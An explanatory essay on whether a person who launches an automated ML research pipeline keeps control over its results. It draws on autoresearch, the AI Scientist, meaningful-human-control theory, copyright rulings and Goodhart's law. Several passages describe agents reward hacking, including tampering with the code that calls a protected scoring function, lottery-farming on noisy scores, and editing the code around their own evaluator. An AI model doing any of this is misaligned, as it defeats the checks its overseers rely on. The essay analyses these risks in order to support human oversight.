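# Does human initiation of an automated research pipeline preserve human intent?

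## What is an automated research pipeline, and what does a person decide at launch?

An automated research pipeline is software that proposes, builds, tests and selects machine-learning methods without a person making each choice. Initiation means that a person launches the pipeline with a goal, a scoring rule, some limits and a supply of computing time. The pipeline then runs for minutes or weeks. How much the person decides at launch depends on the type of pipeline, and there are roughly three types.

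In AutoML (automated machine learning), a fixed algorithm chooses among options that people have listed beforehand. When the options describe the structure of a neural network, this is called neural architecture search. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google published a well-known example in 2016. One network, the controller, specified an image classifier layer by layer, choosing the filter height, filter width and number of filters. The system trained that classifier, measured its accuracy on images kept out of training, and used the accuracy as the reward for adjusting the controller. The controller could combine the listed options in ways its designers had never tried, but it could not add new options to the list.

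Evolutionary search starts from a population of candidates, varies them, scores the variants and uses the best to produce new ones. Program search does the same with pieces of code. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, as a language model coupled with an evolutionary loop for mathematical discovery. The person supplies a scoring program and a skeleton with one function left open. The model writes new versions of that function from the best ones so far, and the scoring program runs and scores each version. Because the person no longer lists the options, and any function that runs and scores well may survive, they have to build nearly everything they want into the score.

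Agentic research loops place even fewer limits on what the system can change. A language-model agent (a model with tools for editing files and running commands) proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what to try next. Chandran and colleagues, who ran such loops for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations, distinguish them from AutoML because the agent may rewrite the architecture, the optimizer that updates the network's weights, the loss function that training minimizes, or any other code in the script. The distinction is not sharp, since in one of their two systems the agent changed only settings and the encoder's architecture and left the training script alone, which is close to AutoML with a language model making the choices.

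### The AutoResearch loop

The Amazon team took its loop from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Tesla. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a small language-model training setup on a single graphics card and leaves it to experiment overnight. Three files matter, and the cycle goes like this:

1. The person writes `program.md`, a plain-text instruction file. According to First Break AI's *Autoresearch*, a set of lessons on the repository, it lays out the loop and adds advice on what to try, what to avoid and how to read the results.
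2. The agent edits `train.py`, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may change anything in that file.
3. The script trains the model for five minutes, whatever the change was.
4. A scoring function in a third file, `prepare.py`, measures the result. The agent has orders not to modify this file, which also prepares the data.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and returns to step 2.

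About twelve experiments fit into an hour and about a hundred into a night. The score is validation bits per byte, `val_bpb`: the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. If the text is B bytes long and the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, then

val_bpb = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ pᵢ

and lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps models with different vocabularies comparable.

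Karpathy fixed the training time at five minutes so that large and small models could be compared on equal terms. As he points out, this means the search selects the model that does best after five minutes on that particular GPU. A researcher who wanted the best model after a week of training has launched a search with the wrong goal.

The evaluator, the program or model that scores each candidate, is also only partly protected from the agent. The scoring function is in a protected file, but charleslow's notes on the code show that `train.py`, which the agent may rewrite, enforces the time limit, calls the function and prints the score. An agent that tampered with the lines calling the function would be reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose, and long runs give it many chances to do so.

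Accounts differ on when the loop ends. Fortune (2026) reports that the instruction file specified when the agent should stop looping and report back, whereas First Break AI gives the last instruction as "Never stop". The second account better fits Karpathy's description, in which each training run has a limit and the person wakes up to a log.

In the more compute-intensive system that Chandran and colleagues built at Amazon, each iteration took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics cards, and the wording of "keep or discard" mattered much more. The system keeps a new script only if it beats the best score so far by a set margin. If the best score has barely moved over five iterations, a second agent reads the history and writes a new direction for the first. In their less compute-intensive system, a person did this between runs. The person launching a pipeline therefore also has to decide who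 or what will change course when the search stalls, which is easy to overlook.

### From idea to paper

AutoResearch starts with a fixed goal, which is to lower a given number. An "AI scientist" system also chooses the research question and writes the paper. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released the first version of its AI Scientist in 2024. It started from a code template that a person supplied and produced papers for about $15 each. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can work without the template.

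The person names a subfield of machine learning. In the first phase, the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It also searches the literature and discards ideas too close to published work.

The second phase, experimentation, has four stages. The system first gets a basic prototype to run, then tunes hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) until training stabilizes on at least two datasets. It then carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, experiments that alter or remove one component to see what it contributed. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. Within each stage, the system builds a branching tree of experiment scripts, each with at most an hour to run. At the end of the stage, a language model compares the scripts at the ends of the branches and picks one as the starting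 point for the next stage. In one run, on networks that learn misleading shortcuts, the system began with a coloured version of a standard set of handwritten digits, then added datasets of faces and birds. The person who launches such a run need not have named any of these datasets.

In the third phase, the system writes the paper from its notes and plots. In the fourth, an Automated Reviewer built on language models writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

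Lu and colleagues tested the whole system by submitting three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. But people had filtered the outputs at each stage, choosing manuscripts by whether the idea suited the workshop, the code correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering the same papers would still have existed, among others and at greater total cost. They are right about the papers, but that does not make the launch sufficient to preserve human intent, because two of those criteria test whether the output matched what somebody wanted, and people applied them after the launch.

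The Automated Reviewer would have been a lenient replacement. It accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected in 2025, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as the human reviewers'.

### What the launch fixes

A person launching a pipeline can settle seven things. Karpathy's loop and the template-free AI Scientist divide them very differently.

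| Decision at launch | AutoResearch | The AI Scientist, without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower `val_bpb` for a small language model | A subfield or theme; the system picks the question |
| Search space | Anything in one training script | Any experiment the models can code and run |
| Score | One number from one function | Judgements by language models, during the run and at the end |
| Data | Set in the protected file | The system picks datasets as it goes |
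| Budget | Five minutes per experiment | At most an hour per experiment, within a total computing budget |
| Prohibitions | Leave the data and scoring file alone | Discard ideas too close to published work |
| Stopping rule | None for the loop; a person interrupts it | A separate rule for each of the four stages |

Even a full set of entries leaves many choices open. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AiScientist, a separate system with a similar name. Each run starts with a research specification, a computing environment, a policy on which outside resources the agents may use, and a time budget. They observe that such a specification rarely determines every implementation choice. Details are implicit, scattered or missing, and the agents have to fill them in from the literature or by their own judgement. The agents also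 have to work out why a run failed, when the cause could be the data, the code, the hardware or a misreading of the brief.

The number of such choices grows quickly. AiScientist ran 74 experiment cycles in 23 hours on a task of detecting insults in text, with no human intervention, and improved on its own best result 18 times. Its score on validation data rose from 0.903 to 0.982, measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random insult above a random harmless comment. After the one round of decisions at launch, the software made every choice about what to change, what to keep and which failure to investigate.

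### Intent, specification, proxy and drift

Suppose a developer asks a pipeline for "a better small image classifier" for a phone app that identifies garden plants. The developer's *intent* is everything they want from the run, including wishes they never write down. They want the classifier to handle blurred photographs, run quickly on a cheap phone, and not label a poisonous plant as edible. They also want code that a colleague can maintain.

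The *specification* is the part of the intent that the developer has put into a form the pipeline acts on: the brief, the search space, the score, the rules and the budget. Here the developer might specify the highest accuracy on 10,000 labelled validation images, with at most five million parameters, no outside data and 48 hours on one graphics card. This specification includes nothing about poison, and it covers speed only indirectly, through the parameter count.

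Accuracy on those images and the number of parameters are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer wants. The parameter count is the less reliable proxy because an image network applies the same filter at every position in the picture, so two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. A held-out test, on photographs the search never used, would reveal a network that did well on the validation images only by chance, but it would miss the absence of a rule about poison unless someone had built that rule into the test.

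*Specification drift* is a change between stages in what the pipeline is effectively optimising for. To save time, the first stage might train each candidate for only five minutes, which favours networks that learn fast. The second might train the ten survivors fully and rank them by accuracy. The third might shrink the winner to fit the size limit and allow a small average loss of accuracy, which may fall almost entirely on rare plants. The brief stays the same throughout. Nobody is there to notice the drift unless the developer has planned a checkpoint, a pause at which a person inspects the run and may change or stop it.

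### How much research runs this way

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The post proposes that the public track how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

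"Led" is a level on a scale that Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. 杨 writes in *Claude已"主导"Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an account of the post for a Chinese financial news site, that at this level people can give fairly high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the concrete work. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates", the level below "led", or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time.

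So for roughly a quarter of the work, people did little more than start and supervise it. The scale measures who did the work, and a task can count as "led" whether or not the result matched what the person who gave the instructions intended.

The exact figure of 26% calls for some caution because Claude graded its own share of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. A consistent bias in the evaluator would distort the 26% more than it would distort the steep rise since February.

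Outside evidence is more about the speed of AI development than the share of it that is automated. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group that had extensive access to the company for the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative so that it wouldn't speed up other developers, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

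## What would make launching a pipeline count as controlling it?

Someone who starts a run and goes home has a good case that they still control it. They chose the goal and the score, and the software keeps only results that score well. They also set the budget and the prohibitions, and they can discard the result when the run ends. People delegate to compilers and contractors on these terms every day, and nobody thinks a programmer loses control of a program because a compiler writes the machine code. Requiring a person to make every choice would also be too strict, since no manager could then be said to control a project.

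A compiler translates a programmer's source code into instructions for a processor. Like a pipeline, it makes thousands of small choices without the user's approval and produces output that the user rarely reads. But the programmer stays in control because the definition of the programming language fixes what the finished program must do and leaves only the method to the compiler. If two compilers turn the same source code into programs that give different answers, one of the compilers has a bug, except in a few cases that the language leaves open. Two runs of a pipeline with the same brief, however, can both work correctly and return plant classifiers that score equally well on the validation images but disagree about a photograph of a foxglove. This can happen because the brief fixed a score and left most of the behaviour open, as written goals generally do.

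The contractor is a better comparison in that respect, because a client who hires a builder also gives an incomplete description and expects the builder to fill in the rest. But the builder knows what a kitchen is for, and will call the client if the plans put the cooker under a curtained window. Building regulations also cover much that neither of them wrote down, and the client can visit during the work. An architecture search has no information about what its classifier is for. A language-model agent is closer to the builder, since it may infer from the words "garden-plant app" that poisonous plants matter, but it can ask about them only if someone has given it a way to pause and do so.

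A search over a short list of options is fairly close to a compiler, because the person who launches it can know in advance everything it might return. An agentic loop is closer to a contractor, because the person relies on its judgement about things they never mentioned.

The person can still reject the result, but this keeps a bad model out of the app only if they can recognise that it is bad. Rejecting the result also doesn't undo anything the agents did along the way, such as spending the budget or sending data to an outside service. And the person has to accept or reject the result as a whole. Someone who likes the accuracy but dislikes the code must take both or neither, unless they do some of the work themselves.

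### Tracking and tracing

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person activates them. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control, but they had no detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give an account that engineers could design for, in weapons and elsewhere. They began with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

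One of them, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. If the people behind the system had had different reasons, it would have changed its actions to match, and it would have registered any difference in the situation that mattered to them. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right, but only because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It was tracking the snow rather than the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

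The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. They must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and they must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone involved means well and is competent at something, but nobody is in control because no one person meets both requirements.

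Suppose that the developer of the garden-plant app leaves an agentic loop running for a week, with accuracy as the score. The loop tracks some of the developer's reasons, because it would have found faster networks if they had scored speed instead. To test whether it also tracks their worry about poison, imagine a second developer who is identical except that poison doesn't concern them. If the first developer didn't put the worry in the brief, both write the same brief and, apart from chance, get the same experiments. The process is therefore not responding to the worry, even if the classifier happens to recognise every poisonous plant in the country. An agent that inferred the worry from the nature of the app would be better for users, but it would still act the same way for both developers.

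The developer's reasons can also change during the week. If the developer learns on Wednesday that the app must run on a cheaper phone, a loop that can't accept new instructions will still run until Sunday based on the developer's reasons from Monday.

Tracing can fail here just as it does with the weapon. The engineer who built the loop knows that short training runs favour networks that learn quickly, and assumes that whoever launches it will allow for this. The developer knows that they will have to answer for the app, but believes that the loop finds the best network. One conversation between them would fix this, but only if it happened before the launch or during the week. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the point of tracing is to have somebody able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome, not just somebody to blame afterwards. A person can be fully accountable for an outcome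 without controlling it, as when they settle a question by tossing a coin.

The account does not require the developer to stay and watch, but it does require more than following a launch procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss two earlier positions on the equivalent question about weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, held that a human operator must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. By that standard, a developer would have to approve every experiment, so no unattended run would be under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because control in the morally relevant sense can work through technology and at a distance in space and time. Roorda took roughly the position of the person who goes home. He held that if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying a weapon, no operator needs to be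 involved in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is possible in principle, but object that following a procedure does not give a commander an adequate understanding of the weapon. Similarly, filling in every field of a launch form does not give a developer an adequate understanding of the pipeline.

They also allow for control by restricting a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on a road closed to cyclists. This helps with pipelines, because one with no network access and a short list of permitted changes needs to understand much less about what its user wants.

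Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the account is ambiguous and sets out to resolve the ambiguity so that designers can apply it more easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say outright that their definition does not settle whose reasons count, and that designers must first identify the relevant people and reasons in each setting. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, satisfies both conditions. That is a serious gap in a general theory of safe machines. It matters less when the question is whether a launch preserves the intent of the person who launched the pipeline, because then the reasons that count are that person's, good or bad. A pipeline can therefore satisfy both conditions and still do harm. The account was also built around moral reasons, in activities that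 put life, safety or privacy at risk, so applying it to a preference for tidy code takes it beyond its original scope.

### Prompts and authorship

Copyright officials have had to decide whether a person who types instructions into an AI system controls the output enough to be its author, which is a practical version of the contractor question. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give enough control. Its example was a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image included the cat and the pipe, but also an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper, and running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

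The Office rejected the comparison with commissioning an artist because a client can oversee, direct and understand what a human artist contributes. Under the case law it relied on, a person who has somebody else carry out their idea is the author only if the execution is "rote or mechanical". This distinction is close to the one between a compiler and a contractor. Some commenters had argued that a user who keeps prompting until the output is right shows ultimate control over it. The Office compared each new prompt to another roll of the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. It added that systems which rewrite prompts internally weaken the user's claim further. An agentic pipeline in which one agent drafts instructions for another alters the user's brief in a similar way.

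The leading test of this position is the case of Jason Allen, who entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one, and that at each stage Allen could only accept the whole image or try again. The argument does not cover newer models, which can edit an image step by step. The response also cites an older decision about software, which is closer to a research pipeline than a picture is. In that case, a woman had told a team of programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort its data. The court held that she was not an author because she had only described the kind of program her employer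 wanted.

In a research loop, unlike in Allen's sessions, later experiments build on earlier ones, which favours the person who launches it. But the score is what carries over from one experiment to the next. The person's reaction to experiment 40 has no influence on experiment 41 unless they are there to give it.

Allen's case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). In a separate case brought by Stephen Thaler, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter Human Authorship Remains a Cornerstone Requirement for Copyright Registration* explains that the judges did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because Thaler had named the machine as the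 author and waived any claim to be the author himself.

A German court came closer to deciding this when a man claimed copyright in three logos he had made with an image generator, one of them from a 1,700-character prompt. The Munich District Court, in *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), accepted that human influence through step-by-step prompting could in principle be enough, provided that it shapes the output in an objective and clearly identifiable way. It rejected his claim for all three logos. According to *Skating between human magic and machine*, a commentary on the judgment, he had left many creative decisions to the system, in one prompt inviting it to add other colours if it thought they were a good fit, and the court compared this to instructing a human developer to make a logo. Potomac Law's *US Supreme Court Declines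 to Review AI Copyright Dispute* summarises the court as holding that merely initiating or refining AI output does not automatically make a person its author.

These decisions concern authorship, which doesn't determine whether a pipeline is safe. Copyright excludes ideas by design, so a person can supply the whole idea, get exactly what they hoped for and still have no claim. The developer of the plant app would be happy with that outcome. Somebody who writes every line of a dangerous program by hand is still its author. The officials' reasoning about control is useful here, especially their point that choosing among finished outputs is different from directing how they are made.

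### Four tests

The philosophy and the law suggest four questions to ask about any run. The answers are matters of degree, and a run can do well on one question and badly on another.

1. Could the person foresee the kind of result? They need not foresee the exact network, since there would then be no reason to search. The Copyright Office makes a similar allowance for a wildlife photographer who sets up a camera without knowing which animal will walk past. A developer who expects a small image classifier and gets an oddly built one has foreseen enough. One who gets a script that copies the answers from a file has not.

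2. Did the process respond to their reasons? This is the tracking condition, and an experiment can test it: change what the person wants, put the change into the brief, and see whether the pipeline does anything different. Wishes that never reached the brief are harder to test, and a good result is weak evidence about them, because it may be luck.

3. Could they see what was done? The person needs the code, the results and the trace log, the record of what the agents did, in a form that they can follow in the time they have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put part of this duty on designers, who must not make such checking unduly difficult for users.

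4. Could they correct it in time? "In time" means before the harm occurs, or before the rest of the run has built on the mistake, and how long that leaves depends on the speed of the pipeline. On its insult-detection task, AiScientist completed an experiment cycle about every 19 minutes, so a person who looked in once a day could find more than 70 cycles resting on an early error. Whether people who do look in catch such errors is a separate matter, on which there is some evidence.

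## Why can a search meet its specification and miss the intent?

An automated search can meet its specification and still return something the person did not want. One reason is that the score covers only part of what the person cares about, and the search can raise it at the expense of the rest. Noise also usually accounts for some of the highest-scoring candidate's score. And part of the intent may not exist when the search starts, because people often work out what they want by looking at results.

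### Incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled incomplete goals mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility (the overall value they place on a state of the world) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step by step to push the proxy as high as possible, and the proxy is its only connection to what the person wants.

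Suppose the developer of the garden-plant app cares about two attributes of the classifier, accuracy on clear photographs (a) and reliability on blurred ones (r). The network has 100 units of capacity to divide between them, so a + r = 100, and the developer's value is

V = √a + √r

The square roots express diminishing returns, since the tenth unit of either attribute adds more value than the ninetieth. The score counts only a.

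| Clear photographs (a) | Blurred photographs (r) | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Moving from an even split to the bottom row doubles the score but cuts the value from 14.1 to 10. The last unit is the worst trade, because it adds 0.05 to the value through clear photographs and removes 1 through blurred ones. But a search that began in the top row would have helped the developer for its first 30 units.

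Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers the bottom row. If the machine reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. The theorem holds because, if any reliability on blurred photographs were left, the machine could give up a little of it to become more reliable on clear photographs and raise the score, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be a bad one.

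Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when every attribute has steadily diminishing returns and a real cost. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, however bad, optimising the incomplete proxy ends below that level if the missing attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every optimisation algorithm that pushes the proxy to its limit.

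The plant classifier doesn't meet the condition about the floor. Reliability on blurred photographs can't go below zero, so the loss stops at a value of 10. Many architecture searches are similar, because the worst they can return is a useless network, which the developer can throw away if they notice. An agent with network access and private data can do much more damage, so its floor is much lower. A limited budget may also stop a search long before it reaches the limit that both theorems assume.

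### Changing the score during the run

In the same model, a remedy is for the person to look at the state of the world at regular intervals, then send the machine a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the machine off.

Suppose the search starts at a = 20 and r = 80, and the developer checks after every 10 units moved from r to a. The value rises from 13.4 to 13.8, then to 14.07 and 14.14. The developer stops there because, at an even split, another unit is worth the same on either attribute. A developer who first checks after 60 units finds a = 80 and r = 20. The score has quadrupled, but the value is back to 13.4. After 80 units, the value is 10. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of software, but that doesn't help with losses outside the pipeline.

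The general result depends on each attribute's sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for roughly how much utility the person gains by spending one more unit of resources on it. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, any small change that raises the proxy also raises the person's utility. Larger changes can alter which attributes are most sensitive, so the person has to update the proxy during the run. Repeated updates guarantee improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which happens at the even split in the plant example.

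This guarantee assumes a lot about the person:

- They can see the whole state, including the attributes that the score leaves out.
- They know how much they value each attribute at that moment, and can write this down. The proxy in the theorem is the person's true utility function with the missing attributes frozen at their current levels.
- They return before the search has gone too far, so the faster the search, the more often they have to look.

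The machine must also be efficient, reducing an attribute missing from the score only as far as needed to raise the score. A wasteful machine could ruin reliability on blurred photographs for a tiny gain on clear ones, so the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The machine must not obstruct the updates either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality and people's uncertainty about their own preferences to future work.

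They also consider a machine that doesn't change the attributes missing from the score. If the plant network starts at a = 40 and r = 40 with 20 units of capacity unused, the search can raise a to 60 without changing r, and the value rises from 12.6 to 14.1. This works even if nobody is watching. But the machine has to know which attributes to leave unchanged, and a developer who could list them could have put them in the score.

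The updating remedy has a parallel in contract law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, argues that designers should expect a reward to be incomplete, as economists expect contracts to be. Covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive, so parties sometimes sign an incomplete contract on purpose and plan to renegotiate it when they know more. A person who launches a pipeline with no checkpoints also relies on an incomplete specification, but has no plan to revise it.

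### Luck in the winning score

Even a score that covers everything the person wants can mislead them if it is noisy. Suppose a search tries 150 networks that are all equally good, and each measured score is the network's true quality plus normally distributed noise. The search returns the network with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the network's true quality by about 2.65 standard deviations of the noise.

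On the plant developer's 10,000 validation images, the measured accuracy of a network with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If these errors were independent across networks, the best of 150 such networks would appear about 0.8 points better than it is. The actual overestimate would be somewhat smaller, because every network is tested on the same images and an unusually easy set raises all the scores together.

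*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when somebody picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The paper's simplest illustration, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three averages 0.85. This overestimate roughly triples to 2.65 with 150 options, but rises only to about 3.24 with 1,000.

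In most searches the candidates do differ in quality. If quality also follows a normal distribution, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

(variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of the lead is real. The winner of 150 then scores about 3.75 noise standard deviations above the average candidate, but its true quality is about 1.87 above the average. The best network in the batch would be 2.65 above the average, so the search finds about 70% of the available improvement. Choosing the top score is still the right decision in this model, but that score overstates the winner's true quality.

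Luck's share of a lead grows as a search goes on. Early candidates differ a lot, so most of an early lead is real. Later, when the search is making small changes to a good network, the true differences shrink while the noise stays the same, and a new record may be mostly luck. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper supports this. It replaced some of the simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment falls as the true values of the options move further apart. An agent can also add to the luck by lottery-farming, which means resubmitting much the same method until noise gives it a high score.

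The noise in a held-out test is new, so the winner's score on it is fair on average. That score is no longer fair if the developer tests many finalists and keeps the best, because doing so is another search.

### Goodhart's law

People often sum up both problems, incomplete goals and noisy scores, as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark was narrower and concerned statistical regularities that collapse when used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can make a measure diverge from its goal.

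*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection on noise described above. In their simplest model, the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. They call it the most fundamental type and say that no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also the easiest type to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian statistics, which in the example above would mean halving the estimate of the winner's lead.

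*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. This happens with the two plant attributes, where the score and the value rise together until *a* reaches 50 and then diverge. The developer's limit on parameters could fail similarly, since small networks are usually fast but a tight limit may push the search towards one that is small and slow. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate than the regressional type, because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

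*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers are often long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Optimising against the scoring model then produces longer answers that are no better.

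*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Most architecture searches have no second party, although evolved programs that exploit a flaw in their fitness function can look like one. Adversarial Goodhart becomes a practical concern when a language-model agent can edit the code around its own evaluator.

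El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, i.e. on the tail of the gap's distribution. If the gap is normally distributed, very large gaps are so rare that the best-scoring candidate is still likely to be a good one.

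Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand has a bug that lets it read the answers, which gives it a perfect score and makes it worthless. A search over 150 candidates has a 14% chance of including at least one. A search over 5,000 has a 99% chance, and it will return a bugged candidate whenever it finds one. A developer who saw good results from the small search and then ran the large one would almost certainly get a worse candidate.

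### Wishes that form during the work

In the cases so far, the person knew what they wanted but failed to write it down or measure it precisely. But Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people's standards can change as they look at outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine industry practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each.

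In the standard task, a model extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used the marks to choose among candidate checks. Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they kept revising those criteria as they went. Some added rules when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted rules they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to reconsider what the ban on hashtags was for.

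Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and concluded that people can't completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. If that is right, some of the intent behind an unattended run is missing from the brief because nobody has formed it yet. The study is small, though, and its participants had little time to repeat the process. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing with more time, because they depend on the outputs, but they did not test this.

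Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ran a more structured test with ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, read three model answers to each, and then revised or added to the criteria. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be, and afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

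But Szymanski and colleagues also found that after experts, lay users and language models had read the same answers, their criteria became more alike, often because they all adopted features the answers happened to have. The researchers ask whether some of the drift is overfitting. A dietitian who sees an answer open with its verdict, and then requires all answers to do so, may have discovered a real preference or just got used to the format. So the later criteria are not necessarily closer to what the person wants.

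Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. That idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less consistent than the average, and a change of up to about 4.4 points in one person's rating could be measurement noise.

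Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a system for selecting AI-generated ideas to the ratings from the first round. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but this gain disappeared after they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The estimate is imprecise, so a real gain of up to about 0.45 points remains possible. They found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities, which seems to be evidence against criteria drift. But they had supplied the list of qualities, so participants could not add a new one as Shankar's participants had.

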